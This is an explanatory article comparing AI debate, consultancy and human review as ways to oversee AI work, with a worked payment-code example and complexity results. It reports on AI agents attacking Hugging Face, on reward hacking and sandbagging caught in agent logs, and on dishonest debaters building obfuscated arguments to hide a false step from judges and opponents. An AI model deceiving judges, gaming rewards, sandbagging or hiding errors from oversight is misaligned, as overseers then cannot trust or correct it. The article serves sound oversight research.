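# AI debate and human review compared as ways of overseeing AI

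## What do human review and AI debate each ask of a judge?

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for the supervisor to check unaided. For example, an AI system may write thousands of lines of software in an afternoon, or a report on a scientific question that its reader could not have researched alone. In human review, a person evaluates the work, with or without an AI helper. In AI debate, which three researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about the work and a person decides which of them is right. The judge is the person who gives the verdict or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model that stands in for that person.

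A judge's verdict determines whether work is accepted or sent back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual situation once a model is in use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Developers also turn verdicts into a numerical reward, and training makes the model produce more of whatever earned a high reward. A mistaken verdict does more harm in training because a model rewarded for a faulty program learns to write more like it, so the damage isn't limited to that one program.

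The standard way to train on verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people judging the outputs cannot tell true ones from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

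### One code change, four ways to judge it

Suppose an AI system submits a 4,000-line change to an online shop's payment software. The change contains one hidden fault. When a payment times out, the software resends it under a new reference number, and the bank charges the customer twice. The automated tests all pass because none of them simulates a time-out. The judge is a competent engineer who did not write the code.

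In direct review, the judge evaluates the AI's work with no AI arguing about it. The engineer reads the task description and the 4,000 lines, then decides whether to accept the change. Nobody has told her where to look, so she will find the double charge only if she thinks to ask what happens after a time-out and follows the answer through several files.

Assisted review gives her one AI helper, which summarises, explains or criticises the work. She might read the change alongside a list of nine possible problems, decide which ones deserve her time, and then decide on the change. If the list includes the time-out, most of her search is over. Otherwise she has to find it herself, as in direct review, and she may be less willing to search. Some items will be false alarms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which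 model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as an experimental baseline. A single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions it and decides whether to accept that answer. In the usual version, the experimenters assign the answer, and half the time it is wrong. Suppose the consultant has to argue that the payment change is safe. The engineer reads its case, which relies on the test results, and asks what the software does when the bank fails to respond. The consultant replies that the software tries again. This is true but leaves out the new reference number. She has to decide whether to believe the consultant, which will never volunteer the fact she needs.

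In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning the verdict. One AI defends the change. Its opponent claims that customers will pay twice after a time-out, and quotes the line that creates the new reference number. The defender replies that the bank discards duplicate payments. The opponent answers that the bank recognises duplicates by their reference number, which has changed. The engineer reads this exchange and perhaps a dozen lines of code, then decides who is right about those lines. She has to check one claim about a few lines instead of searching all 4,000 for a fault. But she now relies on the opponent to find the fault, and if it misses the fault and attacks a harmless line, she will base her verdict on the wrong lines.

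### The debate game

The original proposal came from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They started from a ladder of difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks to a machine. Other tasks she cannot perform, but she can recognise a good performance when she sees one. Harder work may have flaws too subtle for her to notice, so she needs another system to point them out, and then she may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. Someone has to find the flaws in the flaws, and so on up. The authors' answer was to let two agents carry on this exchange between themselves:

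1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. Each agent maximises its own probability of winning. One agent wins exactly when the other loses, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the game is zero-sum.

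The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as she felt sure would have picked Bali if that was after Bob's first statement, or Alaska if it was after Alice's objection. The debate therefore continues until one agent has nothing left to say that it expects will change her mind.

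Two further rules keep a debate short. An agent that switches to a new answer partway through concedes. An agent can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's arguments, whereas a human competitive debater has to answer all of them. Irving and colleagues noted that judges might find this second rule unnatural, because someone who hears a moving argument and a misleading one from the same speaker may want to keep believing the moving one.

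The design depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies gives its opponent a way to win. The authors hoped that at every Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They said that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting. Whether it holds depends on the judge as much as on the debaters. In the payment example, the defender's lie fails because the engineer can follow why a changed reference number matters, and a judge who could not follow this might well side with the defender.

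If training reaches such an equilibrium, people can use the model without holding a debate each time. The game can stop at step 2, when the agent gives its answer. The judge's work then takes place during training, which is one reason researchers care so much about using verdicts as rewards.

Later experimenters changed the rules in several ways that affect what the judge has to do. In the 2018 game, the agents choose what to argue for and may agree, so neither has to lie. But in their own small image experiment, Irving and colleagues made one player honest and the other a liar, reasoning that honesty must be the best strategy if the honest player beats any liar. Many later experiments also assign the sides, which guarantees the judge a disagreement to rule on but makes models defend claims that their training may have taught them to reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans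 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required every debater to keep to a broad stance on the topic because they feared that two models tuned for truthfulness would otherwise end up arguing the same position in different words.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let one of the two debaters choose its side. In this "open debate", that debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and the other has to oppose it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) has a similar design, in which each of the two models takes a turn choosing its side while the other argues the opposite.

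Proposer-critic debate drops the symmetry altogether. One AI, the proposer, gives an answer, a second, the critic, assesses it, and the judge rules on that answer. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose, so their rewards are no longer opposed. A critic that found nothing wrong with the payment software could tell the engineer so. This is close to assisted review, except that the author also defends its work.

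Debate formats also differ in timing. When debaters speak in sequence, nobody can answer the last speaker's rebuttal. When they speak simultaneously, each sees only the earlier rounds before writing its statement. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns. They held back each speech until both debaters had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have revealed which one it was. Kenton and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous turns with AI judges and found no significant difference in accuracy. Carro and colleagues nonetheless chose simultaneous turns, citing earlier evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Simultaneous turns take little extra effort, so there is little reason not to use them.

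### The dispute over the baseline

Imagine a judge who always believes the consultant. If the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, this judge scores 50%. If the consultant is right 95% of the time, the same judge scores 95%, having checked exactly as much as before, which is nothing. Now set a debate result beside these numbers. The human judges of Michael and colleagues reached 84% in debates, which is a triumph against 50% and a failure against 95%. (Their consultancy judges in fact reached 74%, so they were doing more than deferring.)

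Michael and colleagues chose the harsh version of consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a non-expert evaluates the output of an expert she cannot rely on. In consultancy, the experimenters make the expert's dishonesty explicit by ordering it to argue for the wrong answer. They split the assignments evenly between right and wrong answers, so the judge starts from the same point in consultancy and debate, and her accuracy above 50% reflects what she learned from the exchange. Julian Michael gave the practical version of this argument in a reply to the post *Open consultancy*. He wrote that if debate is compared with a model that is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to the model completely, without supervising anything.

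The best-known objection is in the post he was answering. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that assigning the consultant a side at random makes consultancy a weaker rival to debate than it needs to be. Someone who needed answers from an untrusted AI would have no reason to make it argue for a randomly chosen side. Kenton and colleagues concede that their consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and Elasky and colleagues call consultancy "artificially weak" when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse.

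Roger's alternative, open consultancy, lets the AI argue for the answer it chose. Training rewards it according to how convincing the judge finds the argument. After training, the user simply takes the side that the AI picks. (Kenton and colleagues kept the judge's verdict as the result in their version, so the two are not quite the same protocol.)

Roger argues that the reward constrains which side a possibly deceptive AI chooses to argue. Let C be how convincing the judge would find the best case for the correct answer, and W how convincing she would find the best case for the wrong one. An AI that knows both values and is trained to convince will pick the correct side whenever C is greater than W, whatever it would prefer her to believe. Ordinary consultancy, too, can beat chance only when C is greater than W.

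Roger also describes a case in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose C averages a small positive number, W averages the negative of that number, and both vary widely. If the number is a tenth of the standard deviation, the correct side wins only about 56% of debates. The open consultant cannot foresee the variation, so it earns the most on average by always arguing for the truth, and is therefore always right. Roger admits that the assumptions are somewhat unrealistic, including the one that each argument is as convincing next to the other as it is alone.

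Akbir Khan, who led one of the main experiments on debate between AI models, disputed that assumption in the discussion below the post, arguing that how convincing an argument is depends on the format in which the judge sees it. Khan can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who sees only one of them might accept either, but one who sees both has to choose. If the false argument is as convincing on its own as the true one, a deceptive open consultant can lie freely. Roger grants that the AI could then make the open version wrong whenever it chose, while the ordinary version would be right half the time, and adds that a coin toss would work as well as consulting an AI in that case.

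Khan's objection seems right for the hardest questions, where the judge has no independent understanding of the subject. But it does not make the 50/50 baseline suitable for everyday use. The AI that submitted the payment software has already chosen its side, and the engineer wants to know whether adding an opponent would help her more than listening to that AI alone. Michael replied to Roger that the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate, in which the AI also chooses its answer. He added that he would not want to use 50/50 consultancy in practice and had intended it only for comparing methods.

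Debate differs from even a fair consultancy in two ways, because the judge hears both sides and the sides answer each other. Any advantage for debate could therefore come from either difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) separates the two with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy comes from refutation.

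Other experiments compare debate with direct answering, in which the judge answers the question alone. Direct answering measures how much the judge already knew. It is easy to confuse with direct review, in which the judge evaluates an AI's answer. The closest match to direct review is a condition in Elasky and colleagues' experiments where the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no argument for it.

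### AI models as stand-in judges

Human judges are slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues needed 19 people and about six months to collect their debates and consultancies, while Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and could cover nine kinds of task with roughly five million calls to AI models. Using a weak model to judge strong debaters also simulates, on a small scale, a person judging systems more capable than they are. AI judges may even be part of the debate method itself. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. Developers could test that model by showing the same debates to people.

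Using AI judges in place of humans leaves open how people would behave. Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether humans can follow and accurately judge the arguments of an AI that surpasses them. An AI judge doesn't get bored after many debates, and it has no professional pride at stake when a debater tells it that it was wrong. But AI judges have other weaknesses, and Elasky and colleagues note that these include favoring longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own output. AI judges can also be more credulous than humans. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the AI judge in Khan's experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, a judge that believes it that often regardless of the truth is right only 50% of the time, and almost any method will look good by comparison.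 Human judges in the same project chose the wrong answer in only 22% of consultancies, compared with 12% of debates (Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*).

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) provides some evidence that AI models can reproduce human ratings of debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, though strong models tended to give lower scores. But the ratings measured how good a speech was, and a good speech can defend a false claim.

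Carro and colleagues directly compared people and AI judges by giving them debates on the same ten scientific and technological topics. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain, and GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Different starting points complicate the comparison, because the researchers had arranged for about half the people to begin with a false belief about the topic, while the models mostly knew the answers already and had little room to improve. When the researchers instructed the models to hold a false belief in half the cases, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. So the paper's title is too sweeping about AI judges. Still, a researcher who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that these debates do not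 help, even though they helped the people.

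## How much human time does each method need as the work grows?

In direct review, the judge's reading grows in proportion to the work. If the AI writes twice as much code, the engineer has twice as much to read, and without more time she has to skim or skip some of it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main version. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they finished. By April 2026 about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the total number was 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown to only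 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. At both the start and the end, about half went through with a human approval and no comment.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had been reading twice as much code with the same care, they would presumably have found more to comment on, though a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment.

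He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers are cautious about concluding that much of the old review was unnecessary, because these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. The double charge in the payment software, for example, would not show up in them until customers complained. The study also covered only one company, which had no limit on its AI spending, and others may not have gone as far.

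The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap vanished when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a human and an AI together closed without explicit review.

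Reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes within a pull request needed their attention. The paper's interviews suggest that the growing volume of code pushed people towards these tools. So direct review of AI-written code is already becoming AI-assisted review, and some of the code gets no human review.

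### Delegating the reading

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That summer, OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days at its premises to examine the records. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

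The three researchers could not have read all the transcripts. If transcripts averaged one million tokens, which is probably too low, and each token was three quarters of a word, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years. Reading just the roughly 63,000 text messages, at ten seconds each, would have taken all three researchers ten hours a day for almost the whole visit.

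So the researchers gave the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers tried to check samples, but excerpts made little sense without much of the surrounding text. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. METR acknowledges that its staff had to defer substantially to the agents, and that the investigation would not have been feasible in the time available without them.

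Delegating the reading had left a smaller pile of text that was still too large to check. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well AI auditors can narrow the search. They gave several models the logs of AI agents, some of which had misbehaved, and set the threshold so that the auditors would flag 5% of the innocent logs. The best auditors caught nearly all the cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a test task, and about 80% of the cases of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do.

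If 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging, an auditor with those rates flags 80 of the 100, along with 495 logs that contain none. A person then has 575 logs to read instead of 10,000, although 86% of them are false alarms and she never sees the other 20 logs that contain sandbagging. The auditor cuts her reading to about a seventeenth, but it still doubles when the number of logs doubles. Hall and Thompson also found that trying to catch every case produces many more false alarms, so the auditor saves the least time where a miss would be most serious.

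Debate's theorists claim something much stronger, that the judge's reading can stay almost flat while the work grows a thousandfold.

### What a debate can settle in principle

The claim goes back to the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, who replaced the human judge with a simple computer procedure and asked which questions it could settle. They required the procedure to run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

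A judge working alone can answer only the questions that she can work out for herself. If one AI may hand her evidence, she can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. She might be unable to construct a timetable without clashes, for example, and still be able to confirm that a finished timetable has none. Computer scientists call this class of questions NP. An opponent extends her reach again. Now the test is whether Alice, the debater who says yes, has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says in reply. Writing H for the judge's procedure, q for the question, x for Alice's statement and y for Bob's, Alice wins if

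∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, if there is some x such that for every y the judge says yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go. A computer could try every possible game, reusing the same memory, but the number of games is astronomically large. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game while the judge checks the rules and counts the score.

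Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes shows how debate saves the judge time. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 primes below 2^20, or 1,048,576, when there are actually 82,025. Instead of testing a million numbers, the judge asks Alice how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If Alice correctly answers 43,390, her total implies 38,636 in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob points to that half. Alice must then split it in two, and Bob again points to the part where her count is wrong. After 20 halvings, one number is left, which Alice has to call prime although it is not. The judge has to do only 20 additions and test that one number.

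In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed that a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE with a judge who works in polynomial time. They called such results "analogies only", since nobody expects trained AI systems to play perfectly on every problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time can also be more time than a person has. If the judge's work grows with the square of the question's length, a question a million characters long can take her a trillion steps. The result therefore doesn't establish that a person could judge every such debate within a lifetime.

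### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure the human time that debate requires. It defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read to decide it correctly. The judge may read bits from the question or the debate, and may choose each one based on those she has already read. The length of the debate does not count toward this number. Deciding correctly means that the debater defending the right answer can win whatever the other debater writes.

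Their main tool is cross-examination. For example, a computation might have s steps, each combining two bits into one by a known rule, such as "write 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise". Alice claims the final result is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes out the result of every step.
2. Bob reads all of it and names one step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge reads the number of the step that Bob named.
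4. She reads Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it.
5. She applies the rule. If Alice's result is wrong, Bob wins. If it is right, Alice wins.

(Bob also wins if Alice's own final step reads 1, since that contradicts her claim.)

If the true result is 0, Alice can write out the computation honestly, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true result is 1, she has to include an error somewhere to reach 0, because correct steps from the true starting point would lead to 1. Bob can then point to that error.

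The cost is easy to add up. With n bits one can number 2^n different steps, so it takes log2(s) bits to name one step out of s. The disputed result is one more bit and its two inputs are another two. The judge therefore reads at most

log2(s) + 3 bits.

For a computation of 2^20 steps (a little over a million), the human judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of them are the address of what she has to check. Doubling the computation adds one bit to the address and leaves the check the same size. The last column below shows how long she would take to check every step herself, at one second per step without a break.

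| Steps in the computation | Bits the judge reads | Time to check every step |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 13 | 17 minutes |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 23 | 12 days |
| 2^21 (about two million) | 24 | 24 days |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 33 | 34 years |

In the payment example, Alice claims that the bank charges the customer once. She would write out every step the software and the bank's system take after a time-out. At the step where the bank compares the two reference numbers, she would have to write that they match, because otherwise her steps would lead to two charges. Bob would point to that step, and the engineer would see that the numbers differ.

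Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the same method to the judge's own work. Whatever procedure a judge would follow to reach a verdict in an ordinary debate, Alice can write that procedure out too, and Bob can challenge one step of it. A verdict that would have taken the judge m steps now takes log2(m) + 3 bits. If m is the square of the question's length, its logarithm is only twice as large as the logarithm of the length itself. This is how the authors reach their main theorem, that the number of bits needed for any problem in PSPACE grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. (Strictly, the theorem concerns a slightly larger class, PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge a fixed reference table for each length of question.)

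No debate can do much better. After each bit, the judge can go to one of two places next, depending on what she read, so a judge who reads k bits has fewer than 2^k places she could possibly read. If any of the question's n bits could change the answer, she must be able to reach all of them, so k must be at least log2(n), or about 20 for a question a million bits long.

The paper's conclusion slightly oversimplifies when it states that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. Twenty is the minimum, and the paper's method needs up to 43 bits if the judge's own procedure would take n² steps, or up to 63 if it would take n³. These numbers are still tiny, so the correction matters little in practice, and far less than the assumptions behind the numbers.

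### From bits to minutes

A person should need no time for the 20 bits of the address, since software can take her straight to the disputed step. In the theorem, that step is trivial, because anyone can see that two 1s do not make a 0 under the rule above. In a contract dispute, the last step might be whether a clause covers subcontractors. The judge might need an hour for that, mostly to read other clauses that affect its meaning. Debaters could cut the argument into smaller steps, but someone has to check that those steps add up to the original question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the general point that counting checks does not establish how long human review takes. The count also doesn't measure how tiring it is to follow two opposed arguments.

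Some theorists therefore count human judgments instead of bits, treating the person as an oracle, a source of answers that the protocol can consult but cannot look inside. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a debate in which one AI makes a series of claims about how a computation proceeds, and the other can interrupt to dispute any of them. An automatic judge then settles the disputed claim by consulting the human. The number of consultations grows more slowly than the computation, and the debaters do not need unlimited computing power, unlike those in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model. A count of judgments is closer to what an employer of human judges would want to know, but it does not distinguish a judgment that takes a second from one that takes an afternoon.

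The AIs' work still grows in proportion to the computation, because Alice writes out every step and Bob has to read her whole transcript. In a debate over a million steps, Alice writes a million results and Bob searches through them, which replaces twelve days of human checking. This is worthwhile as long as computing time is much cheaper than human time, though METR's $400,000 bill shows that computing time still costs money.

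Some protocols use a single AI with no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes one in which the checker again needs far fewer human judgments than doing the task directly would take. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) built and ran another, in which the checker can return the AI to an earlier state and ask it something else. The checker's time grew with the square root of the record it had to verify, so a record four times as long took twice the time. For a record of a million steps, the square root is about a thousand, compared with 20 for the logarithm. At the largest sizes, the AI's side of the protocol also took about 60 times as much work as just doing the computation. The paper presents these experiments as a proof of concept, and they used a program as the checker.

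Debate takes so little of the judge's time because an opponent looks for errors, and the theorem assumes that this opponent is perfect. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that debate keeps verification short by assuming an honest opponent. The opponent also has to be good at finding errors. If Bob finds Alice's false step only 80% of the time, at least 20% of her false claims go uncaught. The judge can't catch them by being careful, because the judge never sees the false step. The assumption is weakest when Alice has arranged her argument to make the false step very hard to find, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

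Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts. Until someone tests this, log2(s) + 3 is best read as the fewest queries a judge could need if everything else went right.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. If she misjudges 1% of such steps, a cross-examination ends in a wrong verdict about 1% of the time, however long the computation was. The halving debate about primes requires 21 checks, so at the same error rate the chance of at least one mistake is about 19%. A calculator would do the additions, but in a debate about history or law each halving might call for judgment. Two formats that seem to need equally little human time can therefore differ a good deal in how often a fallible judge reaches the wrong verdict.

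*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out the consequences of such mistakes for a simpler arrangement, in which a person checks the claims of one AI and no opponent takes part. Let d be the chance that a check exposes a false claim if the person carries it out properly, and c the chance that she does carry it out properly. Each check then catches the false claim with probability at least c × d, and the claim survives n checks with probability at most

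(1 − cd)^n.

This can make several weak checks better than one thorough check. In the paper's example, the reviewer checks a claim about the product of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any error (d = 1), but the work is long, and she is assumed to get it right only 93.8% of the time. She would then accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. She could instead run five quick random tests. Each test exposes a wrong product only half the time (d = 1/2), but she carries it out correctly about 99% of the time. With all five tests, she would accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time.

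However, she accepts a claim only if all five tests go well, so a true claim is guaranteed only about a 91% chance of acceptance, compared with 94% with the single check. The result also depends on assumed numbers. When the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication was halved, the single check also met both error targets. No human reviewers took part, so the assumption that people are that much more reliable on small checks is untested.

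Another of the paper's examples shows how much checking an opponent could save. An AI has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, which the organiser tests at random, making a mistake in one check out of ten. If just one requirement fails, each random check has less than a 1% chance of catching it. She would need more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, so she would do better to go through the list of 100.

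In a debate over the same schedule, the opponent would say that a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organiser then only has to compare those two time slots. Nearly all of the time saved comes from being told where to look. She may still make a mistake one time in ten, so this single check gives her a 90% chance of catching the conflict.

Because each debate ends in so small a check, it is also cheap to have several people make it. Suppose three reviewers each judge the disputed step and the majority decides. If each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

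3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Five reviewers would bring this below 1%. In direct review, the same precaution would mean three or five complete readings of the work.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three learned the same mistaken rule about time zones, they will misread the same entries, and the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as each reviewer alone. Most real cases lie in between. If half of each reviewer's 10% error rate comes from a misconception they all share and the rest from independent carelessness, the majority will be wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding reviewers cannot bring the rate below 5%. Replacing the people with several copies of one AI model could easily make this worse, since the copies are likely to share misconceptions.

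An average error rate may also be the wrong figure to use. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* require the reviewer to be reliable in every situation the AI could create, and a success rate averaged over people or tasks does not establish that. In a cross-examination, Alice decides where the false step goes, so if she has learned which kinds of steps people misread, she can make it one of those. A judge who is right about 90% of steps in general may then be wrong about nearly all the steps that come up for a ruling.

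## Can a debater hide an error that nobody can find?

Alice can also target Bob instead of the judge, by splitting a false argument into so many plausible steps that neither she nor Bob can find the faulty one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The query counts for cross-examination don't account for such arguments, because they assume that the opponent finds every error.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

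Barnes, Christiano and colleagues staged debates about physics at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, which they describe in *Writeup*. Two people who understood the physics stood in for the AI systems, and someone who did not understand it judged. One question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

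The early debates did not work well, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or shifted the meaning of a phrase such as "the iceberg's displacement", which may or may not include the air. The team then required each debater to support a position with two to four short claims. The opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single objection, so the judge had only a narrow final claim to rule on. But the rules treated an argument as correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it, and a liar could exploit this by inventing a very large argument with a small flaw.

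Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they had no fix for this problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument with this kind of hidden error for every physics question they had been studying. They published several examples, which show that people can construct these arguments, but they gave no count of how often judges fell for them, so it is unclear how often the arguments would win. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had checked this systematically.

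The recipe is short. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks some statement A that she and Bob both think has an even chance of being true, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these lines is false. If A is false, the false line is line 1. If A is true, it is line 2, since F is false. Nobody knows which line is false, because nobody knows whether A is true. Alice can split each line again in the same way, using new statements that are equally likely to be true or false. The false line is then equally likely to be any of the four. After ten rounds in all, she has 1,024 lines, and 1,023 of them are true.

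### Twenty checks in a thousand steps

If we round this down to 1,000 steps with one fault, and Bob has time to examine 20 but no clue where to look, he has a 20 in 1,000, or 2%, chance of finding the fault. Alice wins the other 98% of the time. Bob would have to examine 500 steps to have an even chance.

Halving the argument does not help Bob here. In the debate about counting primes, he knew which half to challenge because he could count the primes in each half himself. In this debate he has to guess at every split, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

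Bob may nevertheless be certain that F is false. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that finding its factors is beyond the debaters. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing what they are. Alice claims it has none, on the grounds that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor RSA-2048. (Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular example to cause trouble, because Bob might convince the judge that his own proof is much easier to check than Alice's.)

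Bob cannot win by telling the judge that the argument must contain a fault, because a liar can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has shown a fault, Alice's false argument wins, but if she rejects every long argument whose opponent insists that it has one, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long, sound argument. Spot checks hardly help, since all the steps of a sound argument pass and so do 999 of the 1,000 steps in Alice's. In one of the honest physics arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%.

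An experienced physicist might sense that Alice has divided up the problem in an odd way. But if the physicist's reason is that the approach feels messy after solving many such problems, the physicist has no evidence to show a judge who lacks that experience.

Bob's chances depend heavily on how many false steps the argument needs. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Doubly-efficient debate deals with arguments small enough to search, while prover-estimator debate and the newer "sensitive debate" deal with robust ones.

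### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires debaters to be able to spell out their full reasoning in steps that a careful person could judge. One debater disputes a step in the other's reasoning, and a human rules on that step.

Under these rules, an honest debater can always win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the solution takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T. The number of human judgments stays constant, however long the argument is. If an AI drafted a legal contract, for example, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The result also extends to human judgments that vary at random. In that case, the honest debater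 wins more often than not, and taking the majority verdict of repeated debates makes the outcome more reliable.

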